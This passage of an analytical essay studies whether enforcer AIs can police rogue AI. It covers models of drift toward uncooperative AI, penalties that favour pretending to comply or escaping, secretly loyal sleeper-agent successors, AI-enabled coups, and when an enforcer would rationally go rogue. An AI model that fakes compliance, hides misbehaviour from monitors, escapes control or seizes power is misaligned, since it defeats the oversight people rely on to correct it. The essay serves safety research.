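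Eubanks's calculation fails if something can destroy all the drives at once. Defenders might therefore do better to use a measure that affects every copy, such as the secure hardware in Ånestrand's scenario, than to search for copies one at a time.

### Enforcers that fail together

The 63% figure also depends on failures being independent, and they won't be if thousands of enforcers run on the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a blind spot that lets through 10% of lineages, and that otherwise it stops them all. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 lineages gets through falls from 63% to about 1%. If the blind spot exists, though, about 100 lineages get through. That would be too many to hope they would all die out by luck, and the defenders would have to fight them with enforcers that can't detect them.

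Identical enforcers therefore make failure rarer but much harder to recover from. A rogue lineage that learned to exploit the blind spot could also pass the method on to its successors or sell it to other lineages, and it would work against every enforcer until somebody fixed the model.

Using models from several companies to find rogue AI may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so averaging their answers would remove little of the error. The models had probably seen some answers during training, which may have affected the result, and forecasting is a different task from finding rogue AI.

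Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are more correlated when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and suggests that using different architectures may not make them diverse enough. Checks that don't rely on a language model's judgement would probably be more independent. Defenders could use payment records, decoy servers and hardware that runs only authorised programs.

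### What would make the risk shrink fast enough

The yearly risk is roughly the number of escapes multiplied by the chance that each one ends in irreversible harm. If the number of escapes doubles every year, that chance has to fall by 52.5% a year for the risk to shrink by 5% a year, compared with only 5% if developers kept the number of escapes constant. As in Cadotte's model, enforcers can't easily make up for developers who let escapes multiply.

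To reduce the harm each escape causes, defenders need to hear about earlier incidents and learn from them. Import AI reports that OpenAI is working on a framework for when and how to share incidents of AI misalignment. Prompt disclosure would let other companies fix the same weakness before another lineage used it. But rogue AIs would also learn what defenders had noticed, so some details might have to stay private until people had repaired the affected systems.

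New models have to arrive slowly enough for this learning to keep up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger of AI development into a risk for every month that people use a model and a risk for every increase in capability. Slower development leaves more time for safety research, which reduces both risks, but it also exposes people to the monthly risk for longer at each level of capability.

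In Gan's model, safety research is most useful early, because the knowledge then protects against more of the later danger. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The starting figures are assumptions, but the total hazard falls by about half in both cases.

One such improvement wouldn't be enough against a risk that never ended. Halving a constant risk of 1% a year would only delay the point at which failure becomes more likely than not from 69 years to about 138. Gan's calculation avoids this problem because in it the danger ends once AI reaches a fixed level of capability. If AI kept improving beyond that level, each new generation would bring its own risk of an escape that defenders couldn't contain, and each would have to be safer than the last.

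## Two models of drift in a policed AI population

AI can get safer with each generation only if whoever builds and inspects it keeps improving its safety. AI systems are taking over more of that work, and enforcer AIs would probably help to inspect their own successors. Enforcers could then become less loyal through drift, a gradual change in a population's behaviour over successive generations, even if no single model turned on its developer.

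Two models from 2026 describe how this might happen. In the AI research group EleutherAI's model, well-meaning developers accidentally build some uncooperative AI, which then helps to build more. Lo and Zhao model which kinds of AI multiply when humans penalise those they judge selfish.

### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

EleutherAI divides the AI labour used to build more AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Labour is uncooperative if a later, better audit would flag it and it tends to produce successors that behave the same way. EleutherAI counts labour task by task, so a model that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool. A population of enforcers could therefore have a large uncooperative share even if no enforcer were consistently uncooperative.

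Leakage occurs when cooperative AI development unintentionally produces uncooperative AI. For example, OpenAI's training of the research model behind the July attack sometimes rewarded agents for breaking rules OpenAI wanted them to follow. EleutherAI assumes no leakage in the other direction, since a mistake is unlikely to make a system easier to oversee.

People and cooperative AI also maintain a stock of detect-and-fix coverage, which consists of monitors, audits, filters and corrections to training data. They can correct only the problems they have found, and problems become harder to find as AI systems do more complicated work and uncooperative AI gets better at evading detection.

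The equations are fairly short once human labour has become a negligible part of the total. Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *k* the leakage rate, *r* how well uncooperative labour propagates compared with cooperative labour, and *X* the fraction of uncooperative output that developers correct. For each unit of existing labour:

- Uncooperative output before correction: *G* = *k*(1 − *u*) + *ru*
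- Total output: *T* = 1 − *u* + *ru* − 0.7*XG*
- Change in the uncooperative share: *u*′ = 1.75[(1 − *X*)*G*/*T* − *u*]

The 0.7 appears because EleutherAI assumes that 70% of corrected work is wasted and the rest becomes cooperative. The share *u* moves towards the uncooperative share of new output at a speed set by the 1.75. One unit of time is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of 2.7, about seven months under the central assumptions.

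The fraction *X* depends on how many problems developers have noted but not fixed (*N*), how many they have fixed (*F*) and how many remain hidden (*H*). With the central values rounded:

- *X* = *F*/(*N* + *F* + *H*)
- *N*′ = (1 − *u*)/*T* − 2.27*N*
- *F*′ = 1.27*N* − *F*
- *H*′ = 1 + 2*u*/*T* − *H*

Cooperative labour adds to *N*, and developers turn noted problems into fixed ones at a rate of 1.27. Hidden problems accumulate as automation expands, and each unit of uncooperative labour adds twice as much to *H* as a unit of cooperative labour adds to *N*. All three stocks are measured relative to total AI labour, so they shrink as it grows unless something adds to them.

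### Why the share settles near 25%

EleutherAI's central estimates are that 5% of AI labour is uncooperative today, leakage is 6.2%, and both pools propagate equally well (*r* = 1). Hendrycks would expect the uncooperative pool to propagate better. Even without that advantage, its share rises to about 25%, well above the 10% threshold for high risk, which EleutherAI says it chose somewhat arbitrarily.

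An example with 100 units of AI labour, 25 of them uncooperative, shows why the share stops at 25%. The 75 cooperative units produce about 4.7 units of uncooperative output, and the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of about 29.7. By this stage developers correct only about 19% of that, leaving about 24. Some of the corrected work is wasted, so total output is about 96 units, and the uncooperative share is still 25%.

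The same calculation for other shares gives the direction of drift, assuming that coverage has had time to adjust to each share:

| Uncooperative share of existing labour | Uncooperative share of new output |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 39% |

The uncooperative share of labour is only weakly stable at 25%. Above that level, new output is only slightly more cooperative than existing labour, because there is less cooperative labour to find problems and more uncooperative labour hiding them. If uncooperative labour propagated 5% better than cooperative labour, the equations would have no equilibrium short of a complete takeover by uncooperative labour.

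The drift is slow under the central assumptions. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that point and reaches 20% more than five years after it. EleutherAI also ran the model with randomly drawn assumptions. In runs where the uncooperative share ended above 20%, it typically passed that level sooner, about 1.4 years after AI labour overtook human labour.

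### Getting below the danger line

The share would stay just under 10% if leakage were half the central estimate, if uncooperative labour propagated about 30% less well than cooperative labour, if developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring, or if they fixed the problems they found about six times as fast.

Faster repair alone has limited value, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found. Even if they fixed every known problem almost immediately, the share would still be about 8%. Reducing human developers' mistakes doesn't help in the long run, because AI does nearly all the work by then. EleutherAI concludes that the world should spend roughly three times as much on safety.

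EleutherAI's assumption that all misbehaviour passes itself on to later models matters more than any of these. Most misbehaviour today doesn't, but EleutherAI makes the assumption because it expects such transmission to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread this way, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simplified explanation of the model, calls the shift to misbehaviour that no longer needs human help the most important thing to understand.

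### Where the numbers come from

EleutherAI started from measured rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI used monitors to measure deception and reported rates from about 4.8% for its o3 model to 1.6% for a version of GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind found in audits that Gemini models sabotaged 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but well under 1% when the scenarios were more natural. EleutherAI chose 2.5% as the observed rate. In experiments, monitors have caught between 30% and 90% of agents' hidden side tasks, so EleutherAI assumed that monitoring finds half of all misbehaviour and the true rate is 5%.

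The repair rate comes from Anthropic's reports on its models, in which scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. Nobody has measured leakage, so EleutherAI calculated the 6.2% by assuming that today's 5% is stable and working out how much leakage would keep it there. Any error in the other figures therefore affects this one. EleutherAI assumed that evasion has a twofold advantage because an uncooperative AI has more to lose from a single failure than a monitor does, but it says it has no strong reason to choose two rather than ten.

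EleutherAI admits several other shortcomings. The model holds leakage and propagation constant, although both would probably change as AI improves. It also assumes that corrections never fall on cooperative labour by mistake, that the uncooperative pool hides but never attacks the cooperative one, and that developers don't spend more on safety when they see misbehaviour rising. The last two assumptions matter most when the uncooperative share is large, so the model is least reliable in the most dangerous cases.

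Assuming constant rates also understates the risk. A newly discovered way of spreading might work only until developers block it, but the uncooperative pool could gain a lasting advantage in the meantime. With constant rates and randomly drawn assumptions, the pool's share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. When EleutherAI let leakage and propagation fluctuate strongly over time, it stayed below 10% in only 20% to 27% of runs, depending on how extreme the fluctuations were.

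The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for forecasting, and EleutherAI doesn't present the 25% figure as a forecast. The model gives a good reason to invest in finding problems before investing in faster fixes.

### Four ways to respond to a penalty

Lo and Zhao's model has no leakage, but unlike EleutherAI's, it allows for mistakes in judgment. Humans restrict the replication of AI instances they judge to be self-directed, for example by denying them computing power. An instance judged self-directed loses a fraction *π* of its new copies, called the penalty, and *ε* is the chance of misjudging an instance. An unpenalised self-directed instance finances *m* new instances per cycle of training and deployment.

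There are four heritable types, each with its own growth factor:

- Self-directed instances spend everything on replication and risk the penalty: *m*[1 − (1 − *ε*)*π*].
- Compliant instances spend a fraction *c* on serving humans, and the judges sometimes penalise them by mistake: *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*).
- Instances that only appear compliant spend a fraction *c*_D on fooling the judges: *m*(1 − *c*_D).
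- Escaping instances spend a fraction *c*_E on replicating where humans have no control: *m*(1 − *c*_E).

In Lo and Zhao's example, an instance loses 10% of its copies by complying, 15% by appearing compliant, and 20% by escaping. The judges are wrong 10% of the time. If the penalty is 30%, a self-directed instance is caught 90% of the time, so it loses 27% of its copies on average and keeps 0.73 of *m*. A compliant instance keeps 0.9 of *m* after its service, then loses 3% of that to mistaken penalties, which leaves 0.873. Appearing compliant leaves 0.85 and escaping leaves 0.8, so honest compliance spreads fastest.

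Other penalties give different winners:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appearing compliant | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

A 10% penalty is too weak because self-directed instances lose less to it than compliant ones lose by serving humans. At 90%, self-direction fails badly, but compliant instances also lose 9% of their copies to false accusations, which never affect instances that only pretend to comply. If these two types start out equal in number, pretenders outnumber compliant instances by about two to one after 20 cycles. If escaping took fewer resources than pretending, severe penalties would drive AI out of human control instead.

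Compliance wins in this example only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. An enforcer that shut down every suspect would be imposing a penalty of 100%, which favours pretenders. The range depends heavily on how accurate the judges are:

| Chance of a wrong judgement | Penalties that favour compliance |
|---|---|
| 5% | Anything above 11% |
| 10% | 12% to 56% |
| 20% | 16% to 28% |
| 30% | None |

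Reducing the alignment tax, the burden of complying, also helps. If it were 5% instead of 10%, no penalty would be too severe, even if judges were wrong 10% of the time. But once pretending to comply is no more burdensome than complying, no penalty can favour honesty. The alignment tax therefore limits how well enforcement can work, however strict the enforcers are.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. *Evolving Deception* (2026) analyses agents that repeatedly revise their own strategies in a bidding contest, and describes competition as making deceptive strategies emerge and then stabilise. However, winning bids is quite different from passing an enforcer's inspection,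 and neither study measured the costs that decide the outcome in Lo and Zhao's model.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that design their own successors. If deceiving human evaluators helps a system reproduce, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. The paper suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks, without human judgement. Developers could apply this to enforcers by scoring them on how well they find planted rogue copies, but the score wouldn't show how an enforcer behaves when nobody is testing it.

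### After the restrictions end

Penalties change which types are common, but not which type grows fastest once the penalties stop. If pretenders took over during the period of control, the apparent alignment disappears as soon as control ends. If compliance really spread, it erodes gradually unless people keep giving aligned systems some other advantage.

Suppose humans treat both types alike, and compliance makes the compliant type shrink by 5% per cycle relative to the self-directed type. Over a human generation of 50 cycles, its relative size falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of what it was. It halves roughly every 13.5 cycles, which is nearly seven years if a cycle takes six months and just over a year if it takes one month.

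To slow this erosion, Lo and Zhao mainly propose that humans preferentially restore aligned systems after failures that hit a whole lineage at once. If such failures happen in 2% of cycles and alignment carries a 10% disadvantage, perfectly targeted restoration favours a population in which at most 20% (2%/10%) of instances act in an aligned way. Even this effect disappears once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can restore it, and rogue lineages keep spare copies for this purpose.

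Alignment could erode so slowly that decades of good behaviour wouldn't show it was going to last. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations after restrictions ended, with 50 AI cycles per human generation. In all three, at least 87% of behaviour was aligned on average over the first human generation. But the aligned shares were heading for 48%, 38% and 20%, and humans in the model needed at least a third. The populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to those levels.

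Restrictions on an enforcer can also weaken without being formally lifted. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that learns from human rewards when to put a rule of conduct ahead of its task. If later training rewards only the task, the agent gradually loses this restraint. The loss takes longer if the agent has had more experience with human rewards, but happens sooner if its memory is limited. The same would apply to an enforcer that developers kept retraining on how many rogue copies it removed. Developers could build in an absolute prohibition that later training couldn't undo, such as never entering a hospital's computers. But a mistaken prohibition can also do harm, for example if rogue copies learned to hide in hospitals.

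### Enforcers as judges of their successors

In EleutherAI's model, the AI systems that inspect the next generation come from the current one, so bad inspection reinforces itself. Inspection covers 50% of misbehaviour at the start and about 34% by the time the uncooperative share of AI systems reaches 25%. There is no single moment when humans hand over control and could check that the enforcers are still loyal. As one precaution, EleutherAI suggests developing new AI with older, better-tested models instead of the newest ones. However, the older models might understand less of what they were inspecting.

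Lo and Zhao's judges are human, and their error rate stays fixed. Combining the two models shows what could happen if enforcers took over the judging. Suppose honest enforcers are wrong 10% of the time and a fraction *u* of judgements come from uncooperative labour that reverses the honest verdict. The overall error rate is then 0.1 + 0.8*u*. If *u* is 5%, today's estimate, penalties between 14% and 40% still favour compliance. At EleutherAI's 10% line, the range narrows to between 15% and 31%, and when *u* exceeds about 21%, no penalty works. A disloyal enforcer that reversed every verdict would be easy to catch, so the range would probably narrow more slowly in practice, but EleutherAI's central path ends beyond the point at which penalties stop working.

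Leakage also undermines Lo and Zhao's result, because they assume that compliant instances always have compliant successors. At a penalty of 30%, compliance has an advantage of less than 3% per cycle over pretending. If 6.2% of compliant instances' successors turned out uncooperative, the compliant type would keep only about 0.82 of *m* and lose to pretenders, which keep 0.85. The two papers define leakage and generations differently, so this comparison is approximate. Still, a penalty that favours honest enforcers won't preserve them if developers keep accidentally producing dishonest ones.

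Lo and Zhao doubt that people who kept the final judgement for themselves would stay able to exercise it. Judging AI without AI's help requires skills that take effort to maintain and are useful mainly when AI fails. In their model, the share of people who stay independent settles at the chance of such a failure in a human generation divided by the cost of independence. If the chance is 6% and the cost 30%, only 20% of people stay independent. Lo and Zhao assume that the penalty people can impose shrinks in proportion, so a maximum penalty of 50% would fall to 10%, which is too weak to favour compliance in the earlier example.

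Read literally, this means that independent people have fewer descendants, a change far too slow to matter soon. But companies could dismiss human reviewers for the same reason within a few years. Successful policing would speed up these dismissals, since people have less reason to pay for independent skills when AI rarely fails.

### What neither model includes

Neither model contains enforcers that search for escaped copies. EleutherAI considers only AI labour used to develop AI, and Lo and Zhao's escaping type takes a fixed loss and then replicates undisturbed. Policing would increase that loss and make escape less attractive.

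Removing escaped instances would also be necessary even where compliance wins. Lo and Zhao compare growth rates, so a type wins when its share increases, but the others can still grow in number. With *m* at 1.5, a value they use in several simulations, and a penalty of 30%, compliant instances multiply by about 1.31 per cycle and escaped ones by 1.2. After 20 cycles there would be 38 times as many escaped instances as at the start, although they would make up a smaller share of the total. Enforcers would have to remove about 17% of them every cycle just to stop that growth.

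Both models also describe averages over large populations, so a single enforcer that does irreparable harm, or a group of enforcers that deliberately seizes power, has almost no effect on the results. The AI systems in both models also don't plan ahead. A capable enforcer might comply honestly for years because it expected a better opportunity later, and it would count as compliant or cooperative until it acted. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection and deliberately adapt to it.

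### Measurements that would test them

EleutherAI proposes running new audits on old models. If newer audits keep finding more misbehaviour in the same model, the original audit missed a lot. Once newer audits stop finding more, developers have a good estimate of how often the model really misbehaved and how much of that people noticed at the time. In Anthropic's reports, misbehaviour scores for the same model tend to rise with newer audits, as EleutherAI predicts, but nobody has yet shown them levelling off. To run these comparisons, developers would have to keep old models, audits and records of working conditions, which is cheap compared with training a new model.

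Watching for misbehaviour is less informative. On the central path, the true uncooperative share rises from 5% to 25%, but the observed share rises only from 2.5% to about 8%. Of EleutherAI's random runs, 35% ended well, compared with 60% of those in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour caught up with human labour. For every run that ended well, there was also one that ended badly in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's level, so a clean record doesn't guarantee that enforcers are loyal.

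A sudden failure should be easier to see. EleutherAI tried to reproduce the scenario in *AI 2027*, where a new model is almost entirely uncooperative, by abruptly raising leakage to 90%. Observed misbehaviour rose sharply before the new AI had time to develop better ways of hiding. Detection and repair would then have had to become 30 times as effective to keep the uncooperative share near 10%, so noticing the jump would help only if developers could respond on that scale or stop.

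How well uncooperative behaviour spreads is one of the most important quantities in EleutherAI's model and one of the hardest to observe directly. To estimate this, researchers could train successive models on data or code produced by a model with a known fault, and count how many generations inherit it. Tests such as RepliBench cover only models copying themselves, but faults may spread more easily through training data.

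Lo and Zhao say that their parameters are hard to estimate and that their thresholds aren't forecasts. Their central claim about penalties would be easier to test than the numbers. Researchers could train copies of one model under penalties of different strengths, using judges with a known error rate, and then observe the copies in situations that appear unmonitored. If Lo and Zhao are right, honest compliance should be most common at intermediate penalties. If it kept increasing up to the harshest penalty, pretending would have to be a greater disadvantage than they suppose, and enforcers could be strict without making honest compliance less common. Researchers could then remove the penalties and continue training to see how quickly the compliance wore off.

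## How enforcers gain power, from bee colonies to AI-enabled coups

Accurate enforcers can still be dangerous if they, or the people who control them, use their powers for private ends. Unlike drift, which is accidental, such abuse could be deliberate. Biologists have studied the problem in insect colonies, where an enforcer has little to gain from abusing its role, and in models of societies where it has a lot to gain.

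### Why worker bees eat one another's eggs

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. They therefore compete with the queen to produce the colony's males. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, because workers eat one another's eggs.

Francis Ratnieks, in *Male Production*, a university lecture, explains this by how closely the bees are related. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, so she gains by laying eggs. Whether she also gains by eating other workers' eggs depends on how many males the queen mated with. If *k* males fathered equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

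0.125 + 0.25/*k*

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375, compared with 0.25 to her brothers, so she should prefer her nephews. If the queen mates with two, both figures are 0.25 and the worker should be indifferent. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which lowers a worker's relatedness to her nephews to 0.15 or less. Each worker therefore does best by laying eggs herself and stopping other workers from laying. Workers can do this by watching one another, whereas a single queen couldn't watch all 50,000 of them.

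Ratnieks and Visscher tested this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They put worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies and queen-laid eggs in neighbouring cells of a comb, then placed the comb in another colony. All 15 colonies discriminated against the worker-laid eggs. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) reports that in experiments of this kind, about 2% of worker-laid eggs survived, compared with about 50% of queen-laid ones.

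The experiments in which workers killed half of the queen's eggs probably exaggerated the error rate, because researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. When researchers left queen-laid eggs in place in the 2014 study, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of those in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers over two days. The queen soon replaced most of them, so only about 1.5% of the cells stayed empty. Enforcer AI could likewise limit the harm from its mistakes by suspending suspicious programs so that their owners could restart them.

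### When policing deters cheating

Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, estimated that workers still lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs. In the two colonies where he timed removals, half of the remaining worker-laid eggs disappeared every 27 minutes. But eggs that survived the first day must have become safer, because at that rate practically none would have lasted the three days until hatching.

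Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, calculated when policing should stop workers from laying at all. A worker that lays eggs does less work for the colony, which costs her some brothers and sisters. Laying doesn't pay if the survival rate of worker-laid eggs, relative to the queen's, is below

(1 + 4*r*)*q*/*n*

where *r* is the relatedness between sisters, *n* the number of workers, and *q* the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker produces. In a European hornet colony of 400 workers, policing has to destroy more than 97.7% of worker-laid eggs to deter laying completely. In a honeybee colony of 35,000 it has to destroy more than 99.8%, because the colony hardly notices the loss of one bee's work. Honeybee policing is about 99% effective, and a few workers keep laying.

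An AI system considering escape would be more like the honeybee than the hornet, because it would bear almost none of the harm it did to a huge economy. Enforcers that caught 99% of escapes might therefore not deter it, even if it responded to incentives.

Biologists disagree about how much relatedness explains. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 30 of the 43 species where workers should have preferred nephews to brothers, workers still produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller think workers also police because unrestricted egg-laying would make the colony less productive. A later comparison of 109 species, which Ratnieks describes in his lecture, found the link. Workers policed one another in all seven species where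 relatedness favoured it, and in only seven of the 34 where it didn't. Policing in those last seven species suggests that productivity matters too.

If relatedness affected policing among AIs as it does among bees, enforcers would police one another best when they had less in common with each other than with the humans they served. This would be another reason to avoid a population of identical copies. The comparison is loose, because an AI gets its inclinations from training and because even genetically identical insects can police each other. In one ant species whose workers are all clones, workers attack nestmates that start to breed.

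Bee policing is hard to abuse because every worker can do it and none is exempt. A worker that eats others' eggs can still lose her own, and eating eggs doesn't give her control over the colony. Most plans for policing AI would instead create a separate class of enforcers, with access and powers that other systems lack.

### Enforcers who break their own rules

In *Power and corruption* (2011), the biologists Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modelled enforcers with such privileges to explain why anyone would punish cheats, since people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better. They found that cooperation can persist if enforcers have power and use it to cheat. In a comment quoted by Gizmodo, Úbeda said enforcers are "compensated for their law enforcing by being able to dodge the law".

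In a simplified version of the model, individuals meet in pairs. An individual who cooperates loses 1 unit and benefits its partner. Corrupt enforcers don't cooperate, but they give up 1 unit to punish any partner who doesn't cooperate either. An ordinary cheat loses 10 units when punished, while an enforcer loses a smaller amount, *f*, because of its power.

Corrupt enforcers save the unit that cooperation costs, but lose 1 + *f* whenever they meet one another. If they are rare, they do better than cooperators and become more common. Their share stops growing when the two groups do equally well, which happens at 1/(1 + *f*):

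| Enforcer's loss when punished (*f*) | Corrupt enforcers | Ordinary cheat's average loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | Nobody cooperates |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | Half cooperate |
| 4 | 20% | 2 | 80% cooperate |
| 8 | 11% | 1.1 | 89% cooperate |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 | Ordinary cheating pays |

In the last row, enforcers have no privilege and become so rare that a cheat loses less on average than the 1 unit it saves by not cooperating, so cooperation breaks down. When enforcers have total immunity, everyone becomes a corrupt enforcer. Cooperation survives between these extremes and is most common when enforcers have only slightly more protection than everyone else.

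Honest enforcers can't survive in this example because they bear the burden of both cooperation and punishment. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, found that small transfers from cooperators to enforcers can destabilise corruption. When *f* is 4, an honest enforcer does only 0.2 units worse than a cooperator, so a transfer of 0.2 units given only to honest enforcers would make up the difference.

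Developers can train an enforcer AI and give it a budget, so it doesn't need privileges as an incentive to work. But the company or agency that runs it might want compensation. That operator could use what its enforcers learn on other companies' networks to gain a commercial advantage, or overlook its own escaped agents while pursuing a competitor's. Paying operators openly for enforcement and penalizing this kind of abuse would be safer than letting them reward themselves.

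### Loyalty to one leader

The operator could also want much more than money, such as control of a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize that control. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, far beyond the systems that existed at the time.

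Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out their orders. Any of these people might refuse, resign or warn others. AI that could replace them would remove that check. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent this, because developers could align an AI to a single leader.

Davidson and his coauthors don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law. But they describe how it could happen anyway. For instance, an army could rush during a crisis to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody has made clear which takes priority, the robots could follow illegal orders in some situations.

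Enforcer AIs' instructions could be ambiguous in the same way. If a president declared an opposition party's software part of a rogue lineage, the enforcers might not check whether that was true. The methods for starving a rogue lineage of resources would also work against a newspaper or a trade union. Ordinarily, a government would need many technicians and bank employees to cooperate with an order to use them, but obedient enforcers could carry it out within minutes.

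A leader might also exaggerate or stage an outbreak of rogue AI to justify giving enforcers emergency powers. The public would struggle to check the story, since even the players in RAND's crisis game couldn't tell who had attacked them.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

An AI can be loyal to one person without anybody else knowing. In Forethought's main example, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation does the same to its successors, until secretly loyal AI controls military equipment and stages a coup. Researchers have already built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they can act on them.

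Enforcers that inspect new AI systems would be a particularly useful place to hide a loyalty. Enforcers with a secret loyalty could approve successors that shared it and report honest rivals as rogue. If independent audits had a 30% chance of exposing the loyalty in each generation, they would have an 83% chance of exposing it at least once over five generations. But if enforcers that shared the loyalty ran the audits, more audits wouldn't make exposure more likely.

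The report's remaining risk is that a few people get exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. They could use AI to develop weapons without employees who might blow the whistle, or to hack military robots and drones. They wouldn't have to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

Policing makes it easier to justify restricting the strongest hacking models to a few people, because enforcers need them and there are good reasons to keep them away from attackers. But the fewer people who have these models, the fewer can resist if one of them abuses the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have given their cyber models to many independent organisations, which reduces this danger but creates more opportunities for a leak. A secret government programme would create fewer opportunities for a leak, but would also leave fewer people able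 to resist abuse.

### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that govern their models' behaviour. Models used for AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. Independent groups should test whether models follow these rules, and auditors should examine the models, their training data and the code used to train them. Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model or using one without safeguards. Developers should also share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent groups access to the same capabilities.

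Governments should make these measures a condition of contracts and write them into law. Forethought also wants them to buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. It would likewise make sense to limit how many machines one person could order enforcers to disable.

Requiring enforcers to obey the law would forbid the illegal orders in these examples, but also the emergency lawbreaking that Greenblatt thought defenders might need. An enforcer trained to make an exception for emergencies would be more useful against rogue AI, but also to someone planning a coup.

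Davidson and his coauthors acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, because some, such as outside oversight, can't be removed by one person, and because many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. They also think it is easier to agree on safeguards before anyone knows who will be in a position to benefit. For enforcers, that means settling who may command them before a rogue outbreak, because during one people would be inclined to give whoever was in charge whatever they asked for.

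### When safety depends on the enforcers' choices

Enforcers might also seize power for themselves. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a condition he calls global vulnerability, in which humans stay in power only because AI systems don't choose to seek power, because people successfully restrict what those systems can do, or through some combination of the two. He thinks that if AI development continues unabated, this condition will be much harder to avoid than the more extreme case of a single AI that could easily take over the world.

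Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping an AI's motivations and shaping its options. People already use both approaches against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. In his framework, whether it is rational for an AI to go rogue depends on how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, how likely success is, and how satisfied it is with its present situation.

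Suppose an AI values its present situation at 10 and the power it could seize at 100. Its dislike of the lying and sabotage required lowers the value of success to 80, and it values failure at −20. If *p* is the chance of success, going rogue has an expected value of 80*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which exceeds 10 when *p* is above 30%. As an ordinary office agent with a 5% chance of success, the AI would behave well. If it became an enforcer, with access to millions of machines and the means to disable its opponents, its chance might rise to 40%. It would then have reason to go rogue even though its motivations hadn't changed.

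A clean record in a less powerful job is therefore weak evidence that an AI will make a safe enforcer. Developers could try to make it dislike sabotage more. If that lowered the value of success from 80 to 40, the enforcer would need a chance of success above 50%. But Carlsmith notes that an AI with many routes to power may find one that avoids whatever it dislikes, and enforcement offers many routes. For example, an enforcer could take over machines in the course of its job by claiming that each one had a rogue copy on it.

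Enforcers are one of the restrictions on ordinary AI systems, but they need restrictions too, and any enforcers added to watch them would need restrictions as well. The July agents' readiness to help their peers also suggests that enforcers might side with the systems they were supposed to shut down. Before relying on enforcers, developers could order them to shut down copies of their own model, copies of other models and ordinary programs, and see whether they were slower or less honest about some of these tasks.

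### What it costs to restrain enforcers

People could restrain enforcers by using rivals from different developers, giving each a narrow mandate, requiring human approval, and setting expiry dates. All of these can delay the removal of a rogue copy. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the lineage copies itself, as these illustrative delays show:

| Reason for the delay | Delay | Growth if copies double hourly | Growth if copies double every three days |
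|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves the removal | 30 minutes | 41% | 0.5% |
| People settle a dispute between rival enforcers | 4 hours | 16-fold | 4% |
| Officials extend a narrow mandate | 1 day | 17 million-fold | 26% |
| Officials renew an expired authority | 3 days | More than any hardware could hold | 2-fold |

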